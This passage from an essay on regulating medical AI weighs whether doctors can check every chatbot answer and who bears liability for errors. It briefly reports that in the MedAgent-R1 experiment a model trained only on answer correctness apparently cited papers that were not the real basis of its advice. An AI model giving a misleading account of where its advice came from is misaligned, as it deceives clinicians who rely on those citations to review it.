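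Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. For AI in medical devices, this duty takes effect in August 2027 at the earliest.

### When the cited basis is a wrong paper

The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that the recommendation is based on the source shown to the doctor. When the model cites the wrong paper, this assumption is false, and the doctor may carefully read a real paper even though the advice came from the model's memory. In the *MedAgent-R1* experiment, the model rewarded only for correct answers seems to have worked this way.

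If the cited paper is plainly off-topic, the doctor can treat the claim as unsupported until another source confirms it. But if the paper is relevant, checking the claim against it may require the full text, which a doctor without journal subscriptions often cannot get.

The legal criterion concerns the software's intended purpose, which a single bad citation does not change. But a developer whose product regularly cites papers that do not support its advice would have trouble arguing that it enables independent review. In discussing the criterion, the FDA sets no maximum rate of wrong citations. The agency already asks developers to describe their validation results, so they could reasonably include the share of citations that support the attached claim, who judged this, and whether the judges read full papers or abstracts.

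### Should a clinician check every answer?

Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that clinicians should verify everything a model produces. In one of their examples of good practice, a researcher uses a model to get an overview of a new field, then searches PubMed and reads the original papers. In another, a doctor reviews and edits a model's draft referral letter before signing it. This rule makes sense while models still make serious errors, and it leaves the decision with someone who has examined the patient.

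Wu and colleagues reply that checking every case is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable as models produce more advice. They expect health systems to move towards having clinicians supervise and audit AI systems without reviewing every output.

The seriousness of this objection depends on what checking involves. Clinicians could feasibly make a quick judgement of every answer, but they could not read every source. They submitted about 270 million queries to OpenEvidence in two and a half years. Spending two minutes on each answer would take 9 million hours, or about nine and a half hours for each of the 950,000 clinicians in the study. If each answer had ten references and a clinician spent ten minutes on each one, the total would be 450 million hours, or about 12 working weeks per clinician.

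Clinicians could save the slow check for claims that could do serious harm, such as an instruction to stop a medicine or change a dose, and leave obviously off-topic citations to software. This would still miss omissions, because clinicians cannot select a missing warning for review. For common risks, a product could add a fixed list of questions, such as which other medicines the patient takes and how well the patient's kidneys work.

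Legal responsibility also affects how the work is divided. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). A brief from the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (summarised in Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). Doctors are also seeking legal protection from the consequences of AI mistakes (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026).

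There is a good case for holding developers responsible for errors that a doctor could not reasonably detect, such as a citation to a relevant paper whose full text contradicts the claim. The case is weaker for an unusual dose that any doctor would question. Shielding doctors from all liability would give them less reason to check the output, while leaving all of it with them would give developers less reason to fix their products.

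### Patients with no reviewer

None of this helps someone who uses a chatbot alone at home. The daughter cannot judge whether an answer about warfarin is complete, and no clinician will see it unless she contacts one. Requiring a professional to check every answer amounts to advising her not to use the chatbot, and some people who use chatbots cannot easily see a doctor.

US regulation has so far done little to fill the gap. The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device, even if a doctor can review the basis for them. But the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software, and Covington notes that the January guidance still focuses on products for professionals. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are multiplying while no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

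For patients, most of the review has to happen before release or inside the product. A second model could check each reply for missing warnings, and the product could send people with urgent questions to a pharmacist or doctor. Wu and colleagues' results make automatic review worth trying, but the team tested it on written cases from doctors, not on incomplete messages from patients.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. The agency proposes stricter expectations for products with more clinical significance or autonomy, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. Developers would first test a product on benchmarks and then confirm its competence in clinical use, an approach modelled loosely on how doctors train. After release, they might have to monitor both their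 own product and the general model underneath it, which another company may change. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*.
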